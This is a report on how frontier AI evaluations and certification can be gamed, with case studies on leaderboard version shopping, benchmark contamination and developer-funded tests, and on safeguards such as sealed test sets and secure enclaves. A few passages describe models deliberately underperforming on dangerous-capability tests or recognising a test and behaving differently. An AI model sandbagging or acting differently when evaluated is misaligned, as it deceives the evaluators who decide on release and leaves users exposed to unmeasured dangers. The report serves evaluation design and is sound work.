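# Hidden tests, rotating tasks and protocols fixed in advance: preventing evaluation gaming in frontier AI certification

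## What does certifying an AI model involve, and what counts as gaming the test?

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated requirement. *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that a radio transmitter in the United States needs a certificate from a private body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved. Certifying an AI model would mean making such a finding about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. The finding could be, for example, that its developer (the company that trains it) may release it, or that a hospital may rely on it.

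Much of the evidence for certifying a model has to come from tests, because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and may not know even then. Developers also have a large stake in the result. Evaluation gaming means raising or lowering a test result without making the change to the model that people would infer from the result.

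### From task to decision

An evaluator (the organisation that runs the test and reports the result) may need to know whether a model could attack computer systems. Trying it on a real power station would be dangerous, so the evaluator uses a substitute, called a proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual routine: identify a way the model could cause harm, design a proxy task, try to get the model to do it, and trigger some action, such as withholding the model, if it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a common proxy in cyber testing, the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a "flag" somewhere inside a target computer system.

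A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It supplies the tools, instructions and memory, and sets the limits. These choices can matter as much as the task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test in which the UK institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness with a particular budget, and an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do must work to draw it out, a process known as elicitation.

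Scoring a capture-the-flag task is easy, since the model either finds the flag or does not. Open-ended answers need a human expert, or a second model with a marking scheme, and the marker's errors affect the score. A model's results also vary from one run to the next. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators to run each task several times and report the uncertainty.

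The next element is the threshold, the score or finding at which the decision changes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, defines a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Because these criteria aren't numerical, a count of captured flags can't settle how many systems are "many". Somebody has to judge, and that judgement can be distorted as easily as the score.

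The next step is the decision about release. In September 2026 OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. The company released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### What a certificate adds to a test

An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a single test or measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit more broadly, as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor with access to a developer's files could confirm how much computing power went into a model, or find out whether the developer had played down an unfavourable result.

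In Carnahan and Phelps's scheme, tests and audits produce evidence, someone reviews it and decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirement, and a formal statement follows. The statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer makes it, and a certification only if an independent body does. The current international definition of certification, which Gaia-X's *Certification* page reproduces, still requires "third-party attestation".

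By that standard, nobody certified Astra. OpenAI wrote the threshold, announced the finding and made the decision, so the outcome is something like a supplier's declaration, however careful the testing was. Carnahan and Phelps consider such declarations suitable where a failure would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish offenders and pull bad products from the market. A model that can break into hardened systems does not obviously belong in the low-harm group. One proposal is to have independent verification organisations certify models instead. As the newsletter fathomai describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a government would set outcome-based safety standards and license competing expert bodies to check whether models meet them.

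It is unclear whether the science can support such a finding. In 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, judged it "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. The institute still thought the tests worth running, as a snapshot of what a system can do and as a check on companies' claims. Evaluators now have more written guidance, but the International Network's 2026 document covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out how to interpret the results, which is the step from a score to a finding. A certificate stating only that a model stayed below a certain score, on a certain test, under certain conditions, needs much less scientific support than one declaring the model safe.

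### Gaming upwards and gaming downwards

A developer gains from a high score on a test of skill or safe behaviour. For example, a company that wants to sell its model as the best available for programming can train it on problems that closely resemble those in a well-known programming test.

A developer benefits from a low score on a test for dangerous capability, since a high one may bring delay, expensive protections or a ban on release. A company could run a hacking test with a poor harness and a small budget, then truthfully report that the model failed most of the tasks. This works because the usual procedure relies on an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart find is often unstated: if evaluators cannot get a model to do the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. The score alone does not show whether the model was unable to do the tasks or the tester did not try very hard.

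A developer could also cheat more crudely by training its model to do badly on such tests, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that the developer might have reason to. A model might also underperform deliberately without being trained to. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare this with the Volkswagen case, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test was over.

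Test scores can be too high or too low without anyone acting in bad faith. A developer that gathers training text from the web may pick up test questions by accident, and a team short of time may settle for a weak harness.

Both directions are cases of Goodhart's law, an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 about monetary policy. Once people know that a measure will decide something they care about, they try to influence it, and it stops being a good guide to what it measured. Gasser and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse because models adapt to evaluation with no human in between, even while the evaluation is under way. The claim about adapting during evaluation is too strong as a general description, because a model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed during a test. The adapting happens in the next round of training, or when a model recognises a test and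 behaves differently.

### Five faults that look alike from outside

Suppose a health ministry will certify a model for giving medical advice if it answers at least 80% of 400 questions correctly, with 100 questions in each of the country's four languages. Halden, an invented developer, has a model that would get 70% on any new set of such questions, so the model should fail.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, answers or close variants in a model's training data. If 200 of the 400 questions had been on a website that Halden used for training, the model could recall all 200 answers and get 70% of the rest right. It would then pass with 340 correct answers, or 85%.

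Now suppose that nothing leaked and Halden never sees the questions. It submits sixty slightly different versions of the model, one after another, and keeps whatever changes raise the score. The final version scores 81%, but it would score 72% on fresh questions of the same kind. This is overfitting, which means improvement on a particular test that does not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Feedback from the test is enough to cause it. Evaluators can also overfit when they adjust prompts to bring out a model's best performance. The International Network ranks this among the most common serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and holding back the other 20–30% for the reported result.

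Selective reporting means testing many models or settings and publishing only the favourable results. Halden's model scores 82% in one language and 66% in each of the other three, for an average of 70%. Halden publishes only the 82%. That score is accurate, and fresh questions in the same language would confirm it, so detecting the selective reporting would require the missing results.

A developer can also influence the test itself. Suppose 100 of the 400 questions concern drug interactions. Halden's model gets 34 of those right and 246 of the other 300. Halden, which is paying for the test, persuades the test writers to drop the drug interaction questions as a specialist topic, and the score rises from 70% to 82%. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case in *Benchmarking is Broken*. If two models are equally able, a test built only from tasks that the first solves and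 the second fails will make the first look superior. Developers can also influence an assessment without changing the questions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers who let outsiders see non-public information can substantially affect when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

Saturation requires no misconduct by anyone. It is the point at which leading models score so alike, usually near the maximum, that a test no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on it. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get $R$, and compute

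$$S = e^{-R^2},$$

which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise. If the best model on the ministry's test reached 94% and the fifth-best 92%, $S$ would be about 0.94, "very high" on their scale. Of the 60 benchmarks (standard public or private tests) that they examined, 29 came out as high or very high.

That count depends on how the formula treats test size. It treats a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the comparison. Counting all 400 of the ministry's questions lowers $S$ to about 0.29, which is "low". When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change on their own sample, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same class, but the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the classes.

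They also found that the private benchmarks in the sample were about as saturated as the public ones. The sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to settle much, but the result makes sense because hiding questions does not stop models from becoming good at answering them.

Saturation is a bigger problem for a certifier on a dangerous-capability test than on a test of safe behaviour. If every model passes a test of safe behaviour because it has learned to behave safely, the test has served its purpose. But once all the leading models succeed at the proxy tasks in a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator can no longer use those tasks to rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them, and needs harder tasks to learn which models are dangerous.

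### Which safeguard answers which fault

A sealed test addresses contamination because the developer cannot see its tasks or answers before or during testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US standards agency NIST has begun a similar programme. A continually renewed task bank, from which each round of testing draws a selection, addresses overfitting, and also saturation if the new tasks are harder. A pre-committed protocol addresses selective reporting by recording before testing what the evaluator will run, how it will score the answers and what each result will mean. Using several independent evaluators addresses the developer's influence over the test, because the company would have to sway more than one of them.

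Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a design that combines four measures. It keeps questions secret, replaces a fixed share of them each round, makes validators commit to questions and answers in advance, and spreads control over many parties. They offer it as a "certificate-grade" layer alongside open benchmarks. It has a prototype but no long record of use.

Each safeguard prevents only some kinds of gaming. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate when they act, keeps part of its material private. According to its documentation, this protects against contamination but not against every form of gaming. Secrecy is least effective against a developer that wants a low score, because the developer has no use for memorised answers and can deny the model tools and budget without seeing the questions. A protocol can help if it fixes in advance how hard the evaluator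 must try to get the model to perform well.

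## How have developers' test results misled so far?

The best-documented cases all involve tests of skill, with scores that were or may have been too high. In none of them did a developer keep a score low on a test of dangerous capability. That may only be because such conduct is harder to catch. Outsiders can rerun a public coding test, but they often have to take a developer's word for how hard it tried to get a high score on a hacking test. The cases also differ in intent. In one, a senior scientist from the company has admitted that its team fudged the results. Others were accidents. In the most notorious case, the developer had an opportunity to cheat, but nobody has shown that it did.

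### A special version for the voters

Chatbot Arena is a public website, opened in 2023, where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators, LMArena, turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from their wins and losses. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

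The site converts the strengths into points. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. One of them, Maverick, did very well on the Arena, but the version tested there, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta had released. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta had customised it "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the customised version's battles. Its answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o, when LMArena tested it.

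According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. In Meta's defence, LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions, and the model's name included the word "Experimental". But readers were not told that the score belonged to a model they could not download.

Careless labelling could explain those facts on their own, but evidence of intent came later. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. If so, no single model earned all the scores that Meta published under one name. This is the closest to an admission in any of these cases, although LeCun had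 left Meta by then and does not say in the quoted remark who made the decision.

### Twenty-seven unpublished versions

Maverick was one of many versions that Meta had tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about 2 million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models missing from the public ranking, they also crawled 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and looked at how the anonymous models answered questions about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March, just before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Reka, a small company, had one private version, and academic laboratories had none.

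A company could test all these versions, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. Because scores depend partly on luck and the versions differ, the best of many will usually beat the average. The size of this gain is disputed, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* itself gives inconsistent figures. Its summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but its main text reports about 50 from testing twenty.

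Both figures come from simulations. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1200, with a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. This objection to the original simulation is sound, because the spread determines the answer: a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between them, while a gain of 50 points from twenty requires only about 27. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* now describes simulating battles and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them, so Singh and colleagues probably revised the simulation and left the old figure in the summary. Neither version of the simulation measures what Meta gained, because the researchers had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions.

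LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. Much of the gap between 11 and 100 comes from a disagreement about what counts as a distortion. LMArena simulated identical versions, so their scores differed only by luck. It does not regard a real difference between versions as a distortion. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical reply, says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". LMArena adds that the effect of luck fades after release, because the published model keeps collecting fresh votes.

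The argument therefore depends on whether a version that really does win more votes on the Arena is a better model. The Maverick episode is one reason for doubt, and an experiment by Singh and colleagues is another. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it taken from Arena battles, and compared them with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. But the same copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so the gains came from overfitting to the Arena's prompts.

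LMArena responds that the result is weak evidence about the live site because a language model, not human voters, graded the ArenaHard answers. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena material, so the size of the effect on the live site is uncertain, though it would be surprising if there were no effect.

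Private versions also let a company collect users' prompts. With one version on the site, Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts, and with three they collected 19.4%. Users repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts word for word in January 2025, so a company with dozens of versions on the site can see part of next month's test in advance, even though the test has no fixed questions.

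The most direct evidence comes from LMArena's live leaderboard. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

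LMArena rightly points out that the difference within the first pair is ordinary noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. The margins on the second pair also overlap slightly. But a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise, and here it would have gained four places with no change to the model. One pair of each kind is too few to show how large the gain would usually be.

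The researchers acknowledge that most of them work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few favoured companies. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It adds that it publishes scores only for released models, so companies cannot advertise a high score from a private one. Willison found this answer disappointing. A company can still release its top scorer and have that score published, while the public never learns how the other versions did.

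LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but not the score of a version built to please Arena voters, which will go on pleasing them. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every submitted version's score permanently and to set a public limit on private testing, for example three versions at a time.

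### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. The model receives a real bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts had screened 1,699 problems from an older version, and companies soon quoted scores on it in most major model launches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting these scores.

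The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

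The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited problems, which were ones that o3 found hard. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems in the full set. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score a model could get honestly.

The faulty problems also helped to reveal the leak. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, about the Django software, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. GPT-5.2 named the parameter in its written reasoning and correctly linked it to Django 4.1. A model that solves a problem nobody can solve from its description has probably seen the answer, or something close to it, in training.

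OpenAI then tested whether details of the problems had leaked to three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave another model, GPT-5, the details of each problem, including the original human repair, and 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal them. A judge model graded how much new information the tested model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and repair, with line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

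That shows that all three models had been exposed to some of the problems, but not how many points this added to their scores or which model benefited most. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual problems, which would have let others check the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible commercial motive, because a contaminated test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. But some of the most damaging evidence came from OpenAI's own model. Ganhotra also notes that Anthropic acknowledged, in a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7, that its screens for memorised answers flag some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and two related tests.

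Nothing in the audit suggests that any of these companies trained on the problems to raise its score. The problems and their fixes are in public code that developers routinely use for training, and excluding them would have taken special effort.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. If only about 70% are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The score alone doesn't show whether the tests let an incomplete repair through or the model guessed or had memorised a requirement that nobody had stated.

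### Two accidents with the training data

In the SWE-bench case, outsiders had to infer what was in the training data. The developers of Soofi S, a German–English model that the German government paid for, published their training data, and readers found in it the answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong.

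Many published tests have a training part and an evaluation part. The Soofi team wanted to train on reworded questions from the training parts of 25 tests. This practice is legitimate but slightly risky, because it teaches a model the style of the questions it will later face. GPQA, however, has no training part. Its creators published the whole evaluation set as one file, and the hosting site labels a single file "train" by default. The team's software relied on that label, so it collected the test questions, reworded them in English and added machine translations into German.

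During the phase of training that included this material, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The team was watching the scores and saw nothing odd. The rise was gradual and smaller than the 18.3-point gain on HumanEval, a programming test, over the same phase. The leaked questions could account for most of the 11-point gain or rather little of it.

After readers pointed out the questions, the team confirmed the error, withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated its averages for every model in the comparison. It also found three more tests with the same problem, none of which it had used in its report. It now checks each source against a list of approved parts and screens its training data for strings of words that match its tests. The list is the more useful fix, because these questions had been both reworded and translated, and earlier work by Arena, the group behind the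 chatbot leaderboard, had shown that either change is enough to get a question past word matching. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions lifted a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

This was an accident, and the file label explains it convincingly. But people found out only because the team was open. A company with secret training data could make the same mistake and publish the higher score in good faith.

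Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool, tests models on CursorBench, a private set of tasks that, according to the research group Epoch AI, come from real sessions in Cursor's software. It trained one of these models, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI. A footnote to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor called the size of the advantage "unclear", left the score out of the announcement, and said it had removed the code from the data for future models. It later reported that Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% on a revised CursorBench.

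Cursor deserves some credit for leaving out a number that would have helped it. But outsiders have only its word for what happened, because nobody else can check the figures, a problem Ganhotra says internal tests have in general. The case also shows that keeping a test private helps little when the company that writes it also trains the model, because the people best placed to contaminate CursorBench could still see it.

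### A test that the developer paid for

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with the help of expert mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the test to disclose that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the statements and solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI was holding back.

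Epoch AI had not clearly told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to the problems. Its contract prevented it from disclosing either fact until around the launch of o3. After a critic complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI replied there that it should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part of our agreement". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also said that the organisation should have pushed harder from the start to be able to disclose the partnership.

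No evidence has come to light that OpenAI misused its access. Epoch AI says the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. A verbal agreement is weak protection for a test whose results could bring a great deal of publicity, and this one covered only training. A company can also gain from test problems by using them to choose between versions of a model. An OpenAI employee denied this wider use too, saying the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The short time between the writing of the problems and the announcement of o3 makes the denial more plausible.

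The 50 withheld problems were supposed to settle such questions. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has than on these 50, which are of similar difficulty, something is wrong. But Epoch AI was still assembling the withheld set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced the o3 result, so nobody could have used it to check that result before the announcement. OpenAI was also to see the questions in this set, though not the solutions.

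The deal differs from the Maverick case, though Branford and Kraft treat the two as equally scandalous and write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Meta's team, by LeCun's account, did bend its results. OpenAI had the means to do so and did not disclose that it had them, which gave outsiders good reason to discount the 25% but did not prove it wrong. The distinction may matter less to a certifier than to the company's reputation, because a certificate has to rest on a result that people can trust without knowing anyone's intentions.

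### What would have stopped them

A hidden test would have helped in only some of these cases. On the Arena, the prompts were mostly new, and the problem was the choice of models. Angulo and colleagues sort leaks into five kinds by the remedy each one evades, and conclude that withholding a test stops only the first, in which the questions themselves, reworded or not, reach the training data. The Soofi S case is of that kind. In another kind, the test writer draws on material that the model has already seen. If OpenAI had kept its selection of 500 problems secret, the bug reports, repairs and release notes would still have been in public code. The other three kinds occur when a model has learned how a supposedly open question turned out, when the questions follow a pattern that is very common in its training data, and when it finds the answers during the test.

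| Case | Evidence about intent | What would have prevented or exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Admission by Meta's former chief AI scientist | A protocol naming one version for all the tests, and a check that it is the version on release |
| Private versions on Chatbot Arena | Repeated testing documented, under rules that allowed it; Meta's gain unknown | Registration of every version before testing, and publication of every score |
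| SWE-bench Verified | No sign of intent; the problems came from public code | Newly written private tasks, replaced regularly; secrecy alone would not have been enough |
| Soofi S and GPQA Diamond | Accident, which the developers confirmed after readers found it | A sealed test would have prevented it; open training data exposed it |
| Grok 4.5 and CursorBench | Accident, by the developer's own account | An outside test provider, using code that the developer does not hold |
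| FrontierMath and o3 | Opportunity only; OpenAI denies using it | Disclosure of the funding at the outset, a sealed set ready before the first result, and a second evaluator with its own problems |

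## How is a test kept hidden from the developer whose model takes it?

A test question must reach the computer that runs the model, and that computer usually belongs to the developer. This makes the run the hardest part of a sealed test to protect. But tasks can also leak before or after the run, and through people who don't work for the developer.

### Who could leak a test

The people who write a test's tasks see them first and could leak them. Contracted suppliers wrote all 24,000 prompts in the first version of AILuminate, which tests how models respond to dangerous requests. Its owner, the nonprofit consortium MLCommons (2026), now plans to also take prompts from its staff, volunteers at member organisations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists. This should make the prompts more varied, but it also means more people could leak one. MLCommons will record who wrote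 each prompt and when, which would help it trace a leak but not prevent one.

A task author can also spoil a task without telling anyone about it, by adapting something already online. In *LLM Olympiad*, a proposal for a sealed exam for language models, Cruz and Aji (2026) recommend screening new tasks for near-copies of existing text. They would also bar task authors from entering models in the same round.

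Anyone with access to the task files can copy them. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, adds "canary strings" to its tasks. These are distinctive sequences of characters that evaluators can search for online. A search will find a copied file but miss a task that someone has reworded without the string.

During the test, the developer's staff may be able to read the tasks in their logs. A model with web search could also leak a task by including part of it in a search query, so ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, leaves web search off.

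Scoring exposes the test to more people. MLCommons uses language models to mark answers and plans to send unclear cases to human reviewers. If another company hosts the marking model, that company receives the prompts too. An evaluator can also reveal too much in its report to the developer. SecureBio withholds the solutions and reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't tell which tasks to train for.

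Canada's industry department, ISED, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that publishing test tasks permanently ends their secrecy, and that publishing only some of them weakens the protection of the rest. Developers can use the published tasks to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially. How large a share is still debated.

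A leak during the run usually comes too late to help the model under test, but it can help the developer's next one. An evaluator who will discard the tasks after one use can therefore accept more exposure than one who wants to reuse them for years. A developer can still cheat during the run by reading the tasks as they arrive and sending the hard ones to a stronger system. Cruz and Aji concede that a developer's commitment to a particular model version cannot reveal this hidden routing.

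### Sending the tasks to the developer

Evaluators usually access a proprietary model through an application programming interface (API). They send each task over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its answer. The task arrives in readable form. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what customers send, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that it is unclear whether these promises cover outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was honoring them.

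The developer often knows when a test is under way. MLCommons has to arrange its tests of dangerous requests with each company in advance, because thousands of these prompts would otherwise set off the company's abuse detection. Volkswagen needed software to recognise an emissions test, but Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer is usually told about the test and keeps control of the system throughout. The developer could run one version for the evaluator and sell another.

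ARC Prize accepts some of this risk and tries to limit it. In ARC-AGI-2, the model has to work out the rule behind a visual puzzle and produce a grid as its answer. The tasks are divided into public, semi-private and private sets. ARC Prize runs commercial models on the 120 semi-private tasks through the companies' APIs, under zero-retention agreements. It calls this set "semi-private" because it still expects some leakage. The private set has another 120 tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the foundation's annual contest, describes it as "theoretically free from leakage". Contestants saw scores on the semi-private set during the 2025 contest. ARC Prize used the private set once, after entries had closed (ARC Prize, 2025).

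ARC Prize keeps even the private set on an outside platform, the competition site Kaggle. Google owns Kaggle, and ARC Prize also tests Google's models, though on the semi-private set.

To detect leaks, ARC Prize tracks the gap between models' scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so a model that has overfitted to them should do better there. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked as well. But the sets in ARC-AGI-2 are about equally difficult, so a model would show no gap if it had memorised both or neither. Scores on the private set could distinguish these cases, but ARC Prize does not send that set to commercial APIs.

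Small leaks are also hard to see in 120 tasks. For a model that solves half of such tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{120}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 percentage points. If the model had memorised ten tasks, five of which it would have solved anyway, its score would rise by about 4 points, which is within the noise.

SecureBio makes a similar comparison using holdout sets that it shares with no outside organisation. It regularly checks whether models do better on its other tasks than on the holdout, which would suggest that the other tasks had leaked. This comparison is cleaner than ARC Prize's as long as the holdout stays secret. But if SecureBio tests a proprietary model through an API, the developer's servers receive the holdout too, and its secrecy again depends on a promise.

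Even a developer that wants a low score, as on SecureBio's tests, could exploit leaked questions. It could train its model to refuse them and leave the rest of the model's dangerous knowledge intact.

### Handing over the model

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. An evaluator can download these and run the test on its own machines without showing the developer anything. Developers of proprietary models guard their weights closely, because the weights are expensive to produce and a thief could use them without the developer's safeguards. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

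Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that would see everything and pass on to each side only what it needed. The US standards agency NIST comes close to this with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, launched in July 2026. Data providers give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit their models. NIST runs the tests in a "sequestered" environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the agency protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but not secret information.

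In its July 24 road map, NIST (2026) reported that the AITE programme still had only three tests and results from a single model. NIST chose image-analysis tasks for all three, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The agency hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

An AITE score falls well short of a certificate. Participation is voluntary, and NIST tells readers not to treat a result as an endorsement or expect similar scores on new tasks. The first three tests also don't measure whether a model is dangerous. If NIST adds tests that do, developers will have less reason to volunteer. Both sides must also trust an intermediary, and Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to give up control over how an evaluation runs.

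### How a secure enclave works

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict between the two sides in set notation. Let $P_M$ and $P_E$ be the information that the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and let $R_M$ and $R_E$ be what each requires from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing.$$

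The developer doesn't need to read the tasks, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch the test, but this exposes the tasks. The evaluator wants to know exactly which model it is testing and may want to examine the model's internal workings.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, so the two sides can use each other's material without reading it. Trask and colleagues explain how this works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to produce a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it, so an operator who inspected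 the memory would see only encrypted data.

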